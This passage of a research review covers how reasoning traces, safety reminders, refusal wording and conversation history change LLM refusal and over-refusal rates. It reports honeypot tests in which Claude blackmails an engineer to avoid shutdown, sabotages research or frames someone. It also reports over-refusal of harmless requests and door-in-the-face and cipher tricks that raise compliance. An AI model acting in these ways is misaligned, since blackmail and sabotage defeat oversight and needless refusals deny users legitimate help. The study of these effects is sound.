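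The absolute gains are small because every error rate was already below 3%, except for refusals of the harder harmless requests. The Princeton team, by contrast, had chosen harmful prompts that their models often failed on. Model size and safety training could also explain why the two sets of results differ. The system card has no control for the content of the extra reasoning.

### Reasoning patterns that lower safety

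If the content of a trace matters, changing the style of reasoning should change how often a model complies, even when the amount of reasoning stays about the same. Yan and colleagues tested this with three habits that save a model effort: looking for confirmation of its first idea without re-examining it, relying on familiar shortcuts, and settling for following only part of the instructions. None is harmful in itself, and all three also appear in traces about mathematics.

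In one experiment they began the model's reasoning with a sentence announcing such a habit, for example that it would "seek simple confirmation" of its answer. In the control condition they told the model to avoid the habit. Averaged over eight models, encouraging the habits led to a rate of harmful responses about 10% higher than in the control. Both conditions added an instruction about how to reason, so the presence of an extra sentence cannot explain the difference. However, the control may have improved safety by asking for care, so the habits may not account for the whole difference.

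A second experiment varied the habits in training data. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini rewrite worked solutions to school mathematics problems, either adding or removing the habits while keeping the length similar. They trained each of the eight models on both versions and then tested it with harmful requests. The table shows the percentage-point change in the rate of harmful responses for some of the models.

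| Model | Trained without the habits | Trained with the habits |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | −5.69 | +22.17 |
| Phi3.5-Mini | −6.77 | +21.27 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | −2.07 | +21.07 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | +29.20 | +36.00 |
| OLMo2-1B | +1.00 | +0.29 |

All eight models became more harmful when trained with the habits. When trained without them, five became less harmful and only OLMo2-1B became more harmful, by less than a point. Another control used the same kind of mathematics questions but asked the models only to copy earlier text. It changed the rate of harmful responses by −0.05 points, compared with +5.27 for training on reasoning, so exposure to the wording of mathematics problems does not explain the increase.

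These results are strong evidence for a content effect, but the content acted differently in the two experiments. The inserted sentence influenced the model while it was answering, whereas the training data changed the model's weights. The researchers found that the training altered neurons involved in both refusal and mathematics, so a model trained this way might comply more often even if it wrote no trace. One could measure how much of the harm comes through the trace by having the other version answer from the traces of the model trained with the habits.

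### When the model judges someone else's text

Companies also use language models as filters that label a message safe or unsafe before anyone acts on it. The label is a single word, so researchers can measure its probability at any point in the reasoning. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) did this at Apple and found that reasoning usually raised accuracy but made the filters worse at the settings that matter most in practice.

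A filter that blocks one harmless message in ten is of little use, so the researchers set the cut-off to flag at most 1% of harmless texts and measured what share of unsafe texts it still caught. A version of Llama 3 8B trained for the task caught 40.0% when it answered directly and only 13.8% when it reasoned first. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that they did not retrain, caught 30.6% when it answered directly and 16.8% when it reasoned first.

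The cause is the model's confidence. After reasoning, nearly all its verdicts, including the wrong ones, had a probability close to 0 or 1. Harmless texts that it misjudged scored as high as truly unsafe ones, so raising the cut-off could not separate them. Without reasoning, wrong verdicts tended to have middling probabilities, so a strict cut-off removed them.

Chegini and colleagues interrupted the reasoning after each token and measured the probability of "unsafe". For one harmless message, it rose from 9% to 99%. Among harmless texts that the model went on to flag, the average probability rose steadily through the reasoning. This is partly a selection effect, because only texts that ended with a high probability were included. But the probability did change during the reasoning, which shows that a verdict on safety can change completely after the first token.

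That is consistent with the Princeton study, which found that the early signal predicts most but not all outcomes. It suggests that reasoning influences the outcome when the first impression is weak or wrong, though in those cases it can also lead a model into a mistake. Instructing the filters to flag a text only if they were, say, 90% certain recovered part of the loss. For the related task of spotting answers that a source does not support, averaging the scores with and without reasoning worked better. On one set of questions about Covid-19, QwQ-32B caught 26.6% of the unsupported answers without reasoning, 70.6% with reasoning and 79.2% with the two scores averaged, again with at most 1% false alarms.

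## Adding safety reasoning by prompt or by training

If reasoning models seldom deliberate about safety on their own, a developer can insert safety reasoning into the trace or train the model on examples that contain it. Both approaches assume that the meaning of the added text will make the model safer.

### Teaching a model to reason over the rules

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), which describes how the company trained its first reasoning models, introduced the idea that a model should reason over a written safety policy before it answers. The paper gives two reasons why earlier models still answered harmful requests and refused harmless ones. They had to respond without time to think through borderline cases, and they had to infer the rules from large sets of labelled examples because training never showed them the rules. The method gives models both time to reason and the text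 of the rules, so it changes the process and the content of their reasoning at once.

Training starts with a reasoning model that has seen no safety data. OpenAI puts the relevant part of its policy into the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, and collects the model's reasoning traces and answers to safety-related requests. A second model, also given the policy, filters out the poor ones, so nobody has to write example traces or answers by hand. OpenAI then deletes the policy from the prompts and trains the model on the remaining examples. The traces still refer to the rules, so the model has to learn to recall rules that are no longer in the prompt. In a final stage of reinforcement learning, a scoring model given the policy rewards good answers.

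In OpenAI's illustration, a user writes in a simple letter-substitution code to ask how to take payments for a pornography site that the police cannot trace. In its written reasoning, o1 decodes the message, identifies the code as a trick, and checks the policy on helping people break the law. It then refuses. The written steps look useful here because a model can hardly apply a rule to a request it has not decoded.

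OpenAI reports that o1 beat GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro at resisting disguised harmful requests while also refusing fewer harmless ones. Improvement on both measures suggests better judgement. But o1 differed from those models in many ways besides knowing the policy, such as reasoning at length before answering. Removing one of the training stages would show which stage matters, but not whether the policy does, because both stages use it. Isolating the effect of the policy's content would require a second copy of o1 trained on the same requests and answers, with reasoning traces of the same length that never mention a rule. If that copy did as well, practice at pausing before answering would be enough to explain the improvement.

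*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes the unsafe behaviour that remains in reasoning models after such training to the base model, and uses this to make them safer while they answer. If the attribution is right, learned safety reasoning does not fully replace the base model's unsafe tendencies.

### Putting a reminder into the trace

Inserting a reminder takes fewer resources than training because it doesn't change the model's weights. Ri and colleagues tested three defences that work during reasoning on the four models in which they had found early signs of the decision to refuse.

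- SafePath starts every trace with the words "Let's think about safety first."
- PSR, short for progressive self-reflection, stops the model after every 32 tokens and asks it in a separate call whether the text so far is harmful. If the model says yes, the software throws those tokens away and has it write them again, with up to four rounds of reflection per prompt.
- SafeRemind looks for moments when the model suddenly becomes sure of its next token. It then inserts "Wait, let me think again. Does this request involve potentially harmful content?", up to three times per prompt.

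SafeRemind measures certainty by entropy, H = −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each possible next token. Entropy is low when one token is much more likely than the others. SafeRemind inserts the reminder when H drops more than 1.5 standard deviations below its average over a ten-token window.

In the table, the first figure in each cell is the ASR and the second is the ORR, both in per cent.

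| Defence | Olmo-3-7B-Think | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4-Reasoning | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.6, 21.2 | 86.9, 6.0 | 47.3, 38.5 | 26.5, 44.9 |
| SafePath | 30.7, 49.1 | 68.2, 13.5 | 31.9, 71.9 | 22.5, 48.8 |
| PSR | 38.0, 43.5 | 86.9, 6.1 | 32.7, 70.6 | 29.8, 42.7 |
| SafeRemind | 32.5, 44.9 | 80.8, 11.0 | 33.3, 70.4 | 21.3, 49.2 |

SafePath cut Olmo's attack success rate by more than half but more than doubled its over-refusal rate. No defence improved both rates in any model. Ri and colleagues conclude that the safety reminders mostly push models towards refusing.

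That may be too harsh for two of the models. A rough measure of judgement is the gap between the share of harmful requests a model refuses and the share of harmless ones it refuses:

G = (1 − ASR) − ORR

If a step turns a share c of answers into refusals at random, the gap G shrinks to (1 − c)G. SafePath widened the gap from 8 to 20 points in Olmo and from 7 to 18 in Qwen3, so the extra refusals fell more heavily on harmful requests. Lowering the suspicion score at which a model refuses can also widen the gap, up to a limit, even if the scores themselves don't change. If the scores of harmful and harmless requests form two bell curves of equal width, Olmo's original rates imply that no cut-off could have produced a gap of more than about 10 points. The primer may therefore have improved Olmo's judgement somewhat. However, real scores need not form bell curves, and the harmful and harmless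 prompts came from different collections, so the primer's effect may have depended partly on their style. GPT-OSS's gap stayed at 29 points. Phi-4's fell from 14 to −4, so with the primer it refused harmless requests more often than harmful ones.

With SafePath, the average number of stance changes in an Olmo trace also fell from 1.43 to 0.56, and the number that measurably affected the answer fell from 0.19 to 0.03. Ri and colleagues interpret this as a loss of deliberation, but a trace that argued steadily for refusal would also have no stance changes.

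None of these tests replaced the reminder with a neutral sentence, so they cannot show whether its meaning matters. SafePath's five words add almost no computation by themselves. The remaining explanations are their meaning and their effect as a cue for a cautious style of writing. Testing an opening such as "Let's think about grammar first" would help tell the two apart.

Unlike SafePath and SafeRemind, PSR asks its question about harm in a separate call, and the model keeps only its own text. On Phi-4, all three still produced almost the same rates. Perhaps any disturbance easily makes Phi-4 refuse. A version of PSR that discarded random stretches of text equally often would test this. Agents can also fetch a reminder through a tool call, in which case the change of format is another possible explanation for the effect.

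### Training on safety traces

Ri and colleagues also trained the four models with six published methods. The table shows the results for three of the models, again with the ASR first and the ORR second.

| Method | What the model learns from | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4-Reasoning | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 86.9, 6.0 | 47.3, 38.5 | 26.5, 44.9 |
| STAR-1 | 1,000 traces that reason from safety policies | 41.0, 45.5 | 35.8, 45.3 | 71.7, 14.8 |
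| SafeKey | Similar traces, with extra weight on the sentence that settles the case | 56.3, 28.0 | 52.7, 33.5 | 71.0, 19.4 |
| R1-ACT | 959 traces that assess whether the request is harmful | 57.0, 37.8 | 53.5, 39.2 | 54.6, 46.7 |
| ThinkSafe | The model's own traces, filtered for safety | 30.9, 44.6 | 40.8, 40.8 | 18.8, 52.3 |
| STAIR | Structured safety reasoning, then comparisons between better and worse responses | 53.8, 45.3 | 47.5, 38.8 | 26.4, 68.6 |
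| RAPO | Rewards for safety analysis in proportion to the risk | 34.7, 35.0 | 55.4, 53.4 | 44.0, 67.5 |

STAR-1 is the method most like deliberative alignment. Training on the same 1,000 traces made Qwen3 far more cautious and GPT-OSS far less so. In GPT-OSS, the ORR fell from 44.9% to 14.8% while the ASR rose from 26.5% to 71.7%. The content of the traces alone cannot explain why the two models changed in opposite directions. GPT-OSS was initially the most cautious of the four models, and the new training may have overwritten its existing safety training. Its gap also fell from 29 to 14 points, which suggests that it became worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

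RAPO gave the largest gain in judgement in the table, widening Qwen3's gap from 7 to 30 points, but the gap turned negative on Phi-4 and GPT-OSS. RAPO was designed for Qwen3, and the Princeton researchers had to change how it handles the markers around a trace to run it on the other two models. Some of the failures in the table may therefore come from using a method on a model it was not designed for.

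Training on safety-themed reasoning evidently doesn't reliably improve a model's judgement. The content of the traces may still have an effect, but these comparisons don't test for it, because none includes training on the same requests and answers with neutral traces.

### Good conduct with and without reasons

The strongest evidence that content matters in training comes from Anthropic. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop Claude from taking harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer who is about to shut it down. They tested models in "honeypots", scenarios that offer an unethical way to reach a goal. The three kinds they used gave the model a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option in 22% of runs on average.

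The researchers first trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of similar scenarios in which the assistant never took the opportunity to misbehave. This lowered the rate only to 15%. For other datasets, they generated the transcripts with an extra system prompt and deleted it before training, much as OpenAI had done with its policy. The best of these prompts told the model to think carefully about its role, oppose deception and leave final decisions to people. The researchers again kept only transcripts in which the assistant behaved well. These transcripts contained more explicit ethical reasoning, and training on them cut the rate to about 3%.

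The assistant refuses the bait in both datasets, so good conduct alone does not explain the 12-point difference. The number of examples does not explain it either, because the results were similar when every dataset had exactly 8,000 transcripts. The datasets differ partly in how fully the assistant explains its refusals, since even a transcript generated without the extra prompt rejects sabotage because it would compromise the assistant's integrity. Transcripts with fuller reasons may also be longer or differ in tone, and no condition used plain transcripts padded to match.

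All of these datasets had extended thinking turned off. The reasons appeared in the visible answers as explanations to the user, so the experiment doesn't test private reasoning traces. As in Yan and colleagues' experiments with mathematics solutions, the training changed the model's weights, so the model may not need to write out its reasons to behave well. In one example after training, a model facing the blackmail scenario listed five options and rejected blackmail as coercive. Making it act immediately would show whether it also avoids blackmail without first listing its options.

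#### Advice to someone else

In another dataset, Claude advised people facing dilemmas of their own. In one transcript, a security architect for a power grid asks how much automated defences should be allowed to do without human approval. Claude declines to name a threshold, explains why the people responsible for the grid should set it, and suggests how to approach the decision. Training on 3 million tokens of such advice helped as much as training on about 85 million tokens of honeypots. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader automated test of misbehaviour, even though its training data looked much less like the honeypots.

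To produce the advice, Claude first wrote an answer using a prompt that encouraged it to follow its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. A new instance of Claude, given the relevant part of the constitution, then rewrote the answer. Without this rewriting, the misalignment rate was 19%, which Kutasov and colleagues describe as nineteen times higher than with it. Skipping a separate step that improved the users' questions raised the rate only to 2%, a change within the margin of error.

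The training data without rewriting also contained dilemmas and advice about them, so those alone were not enough. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. But rewriting can change an answer's recommendation, tone and length as well as its reasons, so the 19% figure cannot be attributed to the reasons alone.

The researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AI systems that behave well. The best mixture reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. Many of the stories narrate a character's inner reasoning, and some are just about a difficult conversation. Kutasov and colleagues don't know which ingredient helps, and say that any stories portraying AI as kind and ethical might be enough. Training on stories with the same events but no narrated reasoning would help test whether the reasoning matters.

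#### Tools that were never needed

One result from the same study concerns the form of the training examples more than their reasoning. Nearly all of Anthropic's safety training for the Claude 4 models was chat without tools. Kutasov and colleagues took reinforcement-learning tasks in which a user makes a harmful request, kept the user's message unchanged, added definitions of tools that were useless for the request, and made the system prompts longer and more varied. Performance on the honeypots then improved slightly but significantly faster during training.

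This fits the earlier evidence that refusals in chat do not always carry over to tool calls. But the researchers changed the tools and the system prompts together, so the result cannot be attributed to either change alone. The new prompts also added content, such as a situation that supposedly made it acceptable to help with the request. A model trained on these prompts could have learned to examine excuses more carefully, a skill unrelated to tools.

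### Taking a refusal apart

The Anthropic experiments changed whole answers. A typical refusal combines a statement such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" with a rationale explaining what is wrong with the request. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 harmful requests, varying only the wording of the responses to the harmful requests. The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B, with figures for two test sets in each cell. The harmless requests all sound dangerous, such as asking how to blow up a balloon.

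| Response in the safety examples | Harmless requests answered | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Statement, then rationale | 39%, 41% | 2%, 2% |
| Statement only | 48%, 44% | 3%, 2% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then rationale | 44%, 46% | 2%, 4% |
| One of 15 different statements, with rationale | 55%, 55% | 2%, 2% |
| Rationale, then statement | 60%, 54% | 2%, 4% |
| Rationale only | 71%, 60% | 2%, 6% |
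| One-sentence rationale only | 74%, 65% | 2%, 5% |

Dropping the statement greatly reduced over-refusal with little loss of safety. Length does not explain this, because a one-sentence rationale worked as well as a longer one. Kim and Kim found the same pattern without any training when they put two or three sample refusals in the prompt. Llama answered 81% of the harmless requests in the first test set when the samples gave only a rationale, and 52% when they also included a statement.

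The "Thank you for asking!" row helps separate the effect of form from that of content, because the phrase contains no refusal and doesn't mention safety. Putting it before each rationale still lowered the share of harmless requests answered on the first test set from 71% to 44%. That is a drop of 27 points, compared with 32 for a real refusal statement, so most of the damage evidently came from having a fixed opening. The model probably learns to associate the phrase with one kind of answer, which alarming words then trigger. When asked how to fix a cracked pipe, one model trained this way thanked the user and warned that working with pipes could be dangerous.

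The model's uncertainty about its first token fits this explanation. On harmful requests, the entropy of that token was 0.04 when the training data included a refusal statement and 1.11 when it didn't. After training on the fixed opening, the model nearly always begins the same way, and the rest of its response tends to be consistent with that beginning.

The rationale's meaning also had an effect. In another pair of conditions, Kim and Kim changed only whether the rationale named the requested act, as in "Counterfeiting money is illegal", or used a general phrase such as "this kind of behavior". The edits were minimal, so length and position barely changed. With specific rationales, Llama answered 80% and 72% of the harmless requests in the two sets, compared with 66% and 60% with general ones. It also answered slightly more harmful requests, 4% and 5% compared with 3% and 2%, so a little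 of the gain may reflect Llama answering more requests of any kind. Still, this is one of the cleaner demonstrations of a content effect in safety training, because the conditions differ in little except what the text refers to.

### Explaining the request before refusing

In *Think Before Refusal*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) had models explain a request before deciding how to respond, whereas in the training data just described, the rationale is part of the answer. They began with prompts alone. Asking Llama-2-7B-chat to explain the question step by step before answering raised the share of harmless requests it answered from 84% to 94%, and Gemma-7B's share rose from 52% to 68%. With this prompt, neither model answered more than 1% of the harmful requests.

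Si and colleagues then trained 15 base models on 1,800 ordinary examples and 200 harmful requests, with or without a reflection before each refusal. In Llama-2-70B, reflections written by GPT-4 raised the share of harmless requests answered from 64% to 96%, while the share of harmful requests answered stayed at 1% or below. When they raised the share of safety examples with a reflection from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points, Llama-2-7B refused fewer and fewer harmless requests.

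The study had no filler or length-matched condition, and Kim and Kim's experiment suggests that part of the gain may come from where the refusal appears. Putting a reflection first moves the standard refusal away from the start of the response. In Llama-3.1-8B, moving the refusal statement to the end while keeping the same rationale raised the share of harmless requests answered from 39% to 60%. Training on an unrelated paragraph followed by a refusal would show how much of the benefit comes from position.

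Comparing reflections from different sources partly tests whether their content matters. Si and colleagues used some reflections written by GPT-4 and others written by each model about its own training requests. Both kinds reduced over-refusal, but GPT-4's worked better, so the full effect can't come just from having a reflection in that position. The models' own reflections were modeled on five examples that only restated a harmless request ("This query asks for...") and didn't discuss ethics. These reflections still helped, which suggests that some of the benefit comes from identifying what the user wants. Kim and Kim's specific rationales may help for the same reason.

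### Which refusals last

Companies often train a model further after its safety training, and even harmless new data can weaken its refusals. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) tested whether the form of the refusals used in safety training affects how well refusal survives further training. They trained three base models on 9,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful requests, then on another 10,000 harmless ones. The responses to the harmful requests were either stock refusals or NEST targets, which explain the harm in that particular request. The table gives the share of harmful requests that led to a harmful response.

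| Model | Stock refusals, before and after further training | Explanations, before and after further training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49%, 75% | 29%, 59% |
| Mistral-7B | 24%, 87% | 11%, 70% |
| Llama-3-8B | 42%, 80% | 35%, 61% |

Further training removed much of every model's safety, but models trained on explanations were safer than those trained on stock refusals both before and after it. Because they started out safer, their final figures alone do not show that the effect of explanations lasts longer. In Mistral, the rate of unsafe responses rose by about 60 points with either kind of training. Llama provides better evidence that explanations last longer, as its rate rose by 38 points with stock refusals and 26 with explanations. After further training on school mathematics, the share of harmful requests that Llama refused fell from 61% to 16% with stock refusals and from 68% to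 34% with explanations.

Zhang and colleagues argue that a stock refusal is easy to learn and easy to lose because it hardly depends on the request. In a separate test, Llama learned a fixed refusal about as quickly as it learned to answer every harmful request with an unrelated sentence, within roughly 100 training steps. They also measured the size of the gradient, which is how much each kind of response would change the model's output layer. It was 59 for a fixed refusal, 54 for an arbitrary fixed sentence, 26 for one explanation repeated for every request and 7 for explanations written for each request. The repeated explanation is a useful control because it reads like a reason but doesn't refer to the request. Its gradient was larger than that of the specific explanations, but the researchers did not report how safe a model trained on it would be.

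In this study, explanations did not reduce over-refusal. Llama refused 9.6% of harmless requests that sound alarming after training on explanations and 9.2% after training on stock refusals. Kim and Kim saw a much larger difference, perhaps because their refusal statements always came first and safety examples made up a fifth of their training data, compared with a tenth here. Another possible reason is that Zhang and colleagues varied the wording of their stock refusals, which reduced over-refusal when Kim and Kim did it.

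The explanations were much longer than the stock refusals. The Llama models' refusals averaged 71 words after training with explanations and 17 after training with stock refusals. To check whether the judge preferred longer answers, the researchers gave it a short refusal and one padded with empty text for each prompt, and it rated both as completely safe. But they did not train a model on the padded refusals, so they tested only whether length affected the scoring, not whether it caused the difference in safety. They acknowledge that they have not separated the effect of length from the effects of diversity or connection to the request. Training on stock refusals padded to the length of the explanations would be a first step toward separating them.

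## How earlier refusals and extra turns change later answers

Refusals used as training examples change a model's weights, but a refusal can also affect later answers just by staying in the conversation. If the payments agent has declined one invoice, it may decline the next partly because it declined the first. That first refusal could then protect the whole session if it was sound, or make the agent useless for the rest of it if it was mistaken.

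### Measuring carryover

Simhi and colleagues looked for carryover in simulated 20-turn conversations, with 100 for each combination of model and dataset. They tested three open models on SORRY-Bench and Do-Not-Answer, two sets of requests that models often refuse. They used four other datasets to test for false answers and for sycophancy, the tendency to go along with the user.

They treated each conversation as a two-state Markov chain, in which the chance of each state depends only on the state before it. With R for refusing and C for complying, their measure of carryover is the trace of the table of transition probabilities:

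trace = P(R | R) + P(C | C)

If the previous answer makes no difference, the model refuses with the same probability p after either kind of answer, and the trace is p + (1 − p) = 1. On SORRY-Bench, the three models on average refused 90% of the time after a refusal and complied 67% of the time after complying, so the trace was 0.90 + 0.67 = 1.57. The excess of 0.57 is the difference between their refusal rates after a refusal (90%) and after complying (33%).

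Refusal carried over most strongly of the behaviours tested, with a trace of 1.59 on Do-Not-Answer. The traces were 1.33 and 1.14 for sycophancy and about 1.12 for false answers.

Simhi and colleagues also averaged the models' activations at the first token of each answer, separately for refusals and compliant answers, and measured the angle between the two averages. On SORRY-Bench the angle was between 43 and 67 degrees, depending on the model, while for true and false answers it was never more than 14. Across all models and datasets, wider angles went with higher traces (rank correlation 0.78). They describe this as a "geometric trap", in which a model's activations have to change more before it can comply once it has refused.

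The paper's own results are evidence against a literal trap. Putting the questions in random order hardly changed the angles but lowered the trace on SORRY-Bench to 1.09. A wide angle therefore shows that refusing and complying are very different states inside the model, but not that the model has trouble moving between them.

### Similar questions get similar answers

The order of the questions could also explain the high trace. Simhi and colleagues arranged them so that each resembled the one before, to imitate a conversation that stays on topic. A question about making a weapon would tend to follow another about weapons, and a model might refuse each because of its own content.

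This could produce all of the apparent carryover. Suppose a model refuses 90% of requests on half of the topics and 10% on the other half, and its earlier answers have no influence at all. If each conversation stays on one topic, the chance of a refusal after a refusal is

(0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.82

The chance of compliance after compliance is also 0.82, so the trace is 1.64, higher than the one measured on SORRY-Bench.

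Shuffling the questions breaks up clusters of similar ones, so the trace should fall if clustering produced it. But the trace should also fall if a refusal carries over mainly to related requests, so a drop is consistent with both explanations. The shuffled traces of 1.09 on SORRY-Bench and 1.04 on Do-Not-Answer make it unlikely that a refusal has a strong effect regardless of topic.

Simhi and colleagues also ran a test that held the question fixed, by picking out questions that had come up both after a refusal and after a compliant answer. It covered only Llama-3.1-8B and 200 questions per dataset. The two probabilities add up to about 1.17 on SORRY-Bench and 1.05 on Do-Not-Answer, so the gaps in refusal rates are about 17 and 5 points. Some dependence on the history remains, but much less than in the headline figure.

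Even this test does not isolate the effect of the refusal. The models always chose their most probable token, so the same history always produced the same answer. If the preceding answer differed between two conversations, some earlier text must have differed too, and an alarming earlier question could make a model cautious whether or not it refused. Simhi and colleagues say that their work does not strictly demonstrate causation. Every conversation also opened with a sample exchange in which the assistant refused, so the test does not show how a model behaves with no refusal in its history.

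The missing experiment would compare two conversations with the same requests, changing only the reply between them. The experimenter would insert a refusal after the first request in one and a compliant answer in the other. A third conversation would replace that whole exchange with a neutral one. All three would end with the same request, harmful in some runs and harmless in others, to distinguish better judgement from a general reluctance to answer.

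### The same request after different turns

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested a technique from research on human persuasion on nine commercial models. The technique is to make a large request, have it refused, and then make a smaller one. Each of the 60 small requests was for a negative opinion, such as which advertising agency is most complacent about problems it has long known about. The large version of that request was for a ranking of every agency, presented as objectively correct, with a statement that anyone who disagreed was a fool.

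Each model received the small request ten times in each of four conditions. For six of the models, the table shows how often they complied when the request came first, and the change in percentage points when something else came before it.

| Model | Asked directly | After a harmless question | After an unrelated refusal | After refusing the larger version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 29.3% | −18.5 | +16.8 | +36.5 |
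| Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | −6.2 | +10.7 | +25.8 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | −29.5 | −30.5 | −16.0 |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 58.8% | −17.8 | −23.8 | −15.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | −34.5 | −12.8 | +5.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | −24.0 | −25.8 | −23.0 |

An unrelated earlier refusal significantly lowered compliance in five of the nine models, but a harmless factual question, which the model answered, lowered it in all nine. For Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two kinds of earlier turn had almost the same effect, and GPT-5 mini complied more often after a refusal than after the harmless question. Without the harmless question as a comparison, the effect of having any earlier turn would have looked like an effect of refusing. The comparison is imperfect because the harmless question was on the same topic as the small request and the unrelated refusal was not.

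The last two columns come closer to isolating the effect of content. Jordan used the same 60 large requests equally often in both conditions, so the conversations differ only in whether the refused request was related to the next one. All nine models complied more often after the related refusal, by 0.7 to 22.8 points. However, some of Opus 5's increase came from conversations in which it had already partly complied. It often supplied part of the ranking it was supposed to refuse, and it then answered the small request at least 97% of the time, compared with 42.3% after a full refusal.

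These questions are very different from harmful requests, and models mostly declined them to avoid guessing. Jordan therefore ran the same four conditions on requests from public refusal tests, excluding the clearly harmful ones and using only prompts that a given model sometimes refused and sometimes answered. A harmless first question made little difference, but a refused request from the same category lowered compliance by roughly 6 to 28 points in all five models that had at least 20 prompts. This is better evidence that refusals carry over, although each prompt ran only once per condition, and the models may again have become cautious because of the earlier request rather than their refusal of it.

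Jordan also cites a 2023 experiment by Wei and colleagues, in which adding made-up examples of refusals to the prompt made attacks succeed less often. So a refusal can have an effect even if the model didn't decide to refuse.

### Safer after ordinary work

An agent's history usually consists of completed tasks. Sun, Liu and Weng (2026), in *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, found that this kind of history made the agents they tested safer. If compliance carried over as refusal seems to, it should have made the agents more willing to do harm. They gave seven open models between 0 and 20 ordinary tasks, such as checking an account balance, and then one of 400 harmful requests that the agent could carry out with the same tools. Every model behaved safely more often after 20 tasks than after none. The gains ranged from 9 points for a Gemma model that was already fairly safe to 52 points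 for Llama-3.1-8B, which went from 6% to 58%. A single task brought Llama to 39%.

To find out which part of the history mattered, the researchers replaced the users' requests, the agent's replies, or both. The table shows how often three of the models behaved safely.

| Content of the 20 earlier turns | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier turns | 24% | 53% | 83% |
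| Real requests, real replies | 62% | 67% | 92% |
| Real requests, agreeable stock replies | 86% | 72% | 90% |
| Random requests, real replies | 26% | 73% | 85% |
| Random requests, random replies | 36% | 77% | 85% |
| Empty requests, empty replies | 57% | 65% | 83% |

Sun and colleagues conclude that the ordinary requests are the main cause. They suggest that a series of such requests activates a more careful "agent persona". On average, adding real requests to otherwise empty turns raised safety by 17 points, while adding real replies raised it by 8.

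The averages hide large differences between models. In Llama-3.3-70B, empty turns reproduced 33 of the 38 points gained from real work, but random text reproduced only 12, so the size of the process effect depends heavily on what replaces the real work. In Qwen3.5-9B, random text improved safety more than real work did. In Gemma-4-26B, empty turns had no effect, so all of its small gain came from content.

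The high scores after stock replies may also be misleading. Those replies were phrases like "Sure, I can help", with no tool calls. An agent whose history consists of 20 such promises may keep making promises, and so avoid harm only because it does no work. Sun and colleagues found that the stock replies made agents worse at ordinary tasks, while a history of real work did not, so the gain from real work is more convincing.

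### Asking the model to reconsider

Developers also add turns deliberately, to make a model reconsider its answer. If the payments software stops a transfer and returns the message "Are you sure? Nobody has approved this account", the agent gets a second attempt. The question also hints that the transfer is a mistake, because people rarely ask "Are you sure?" about a decision they agree with, and the sentence after it gives a reason to cancel. Any one of these might change the agent's decision.

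The effect of a second attempt is the easiest to measure separately, by repeating the request in a new conversation with no comment. Jordan did this with prompts from the less harmful parts of the public tests, sending each prompt that a model had refused four more times to the same model. The share of prompts that produced both refusals and answers ranged from 1.9% for GPT-5.6 sol to 15.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The range rises to between 22% and 34% under the most permissive rule for treating replies on which the two automatic judges disagreed. Most refusals were stable, but enough changed that a study counting changed answers after an extra turn needs to compare its count with the rate from repetition alone.

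How much a second sample reduces bad transfers depends on how much the agent's choice varies on the same invoice. Suppose the agent makes the bad transfer on invoice i with probability pᵢ, and the software allows the transfer only if the agent chooses it in two independent samples. The second sample changes the rate of bad transfers from the average of pᵢ to the average of pᵢ². If every invoice has a probability of 0.5, the rate falls from 50% to 25%. If the agent always makes the bad transfer on half of the invoices and never on the others, the rate stays at 50% however many times the software asks.

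The best-known criticism of self-correction is *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, by Huang and colleagues (2023). According to Liu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Discourse Heuristics For Paradoxically Moral Self-Correction*, it showed that models fail to correct their reasoning unless the instruction includes the right answer. A fair test of self-correction also has to account for the extra attempts. Five rounds of correction produce five more answers, so the test should compare the result with a vote among the same number of independent answers. If the vote does as well, the discussion between rounds added no benefit over the extra attempts alone.

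### Moral self-correction

Early results were more encouraging for harmful content. Ganguli, Askell and colleagues found in *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2023) that models trained with human feedback could avoid harmful outputs when instructed to. This ability appeared at 22 billion parameters, but later studies found it in smaller models and examined what the instruction does.

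Much of this work uses BBQ, a test of social bias. In one question, Mark and Margaret see a child crying alone in a playground, and the model must say which of them lacks empathy. The right choice is "not answerable". Liu, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Intrinsic Self-correction for Enhanced Morality*, asked Mistral-7B to make sure its answers were unbiased, and repeated the request for five rounds. Accuracy improved only in the first round. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, found the same pattern on BBQ and on a test of whether models resist disguised harmful requests.

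In the 2025 study, the first instruction came with the original question, so the model had no earlier answer to correct. The gain must therefore have come from the instruction's wording, not from a second sample or an extra turn. The later turns gave the model a chance to reconsider but produced no further gain.

Free text did improve over several rounds, but perhaps not in the way a developer would want. When asked to make its writing less toxic in the 2024 study, Mistral-7B tended to keep the offensive phrase and add milder text after it. One passage reported that a footballer had called her opponents "a bunch of cowards". The third version still included the phrase, followed by remarks about its insensitivity and its effect on the team. Responses followed a similar pattern for 87% of 300 prompts. The added sentences may have lowered the toxicity score without removing what made the text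 toxic.

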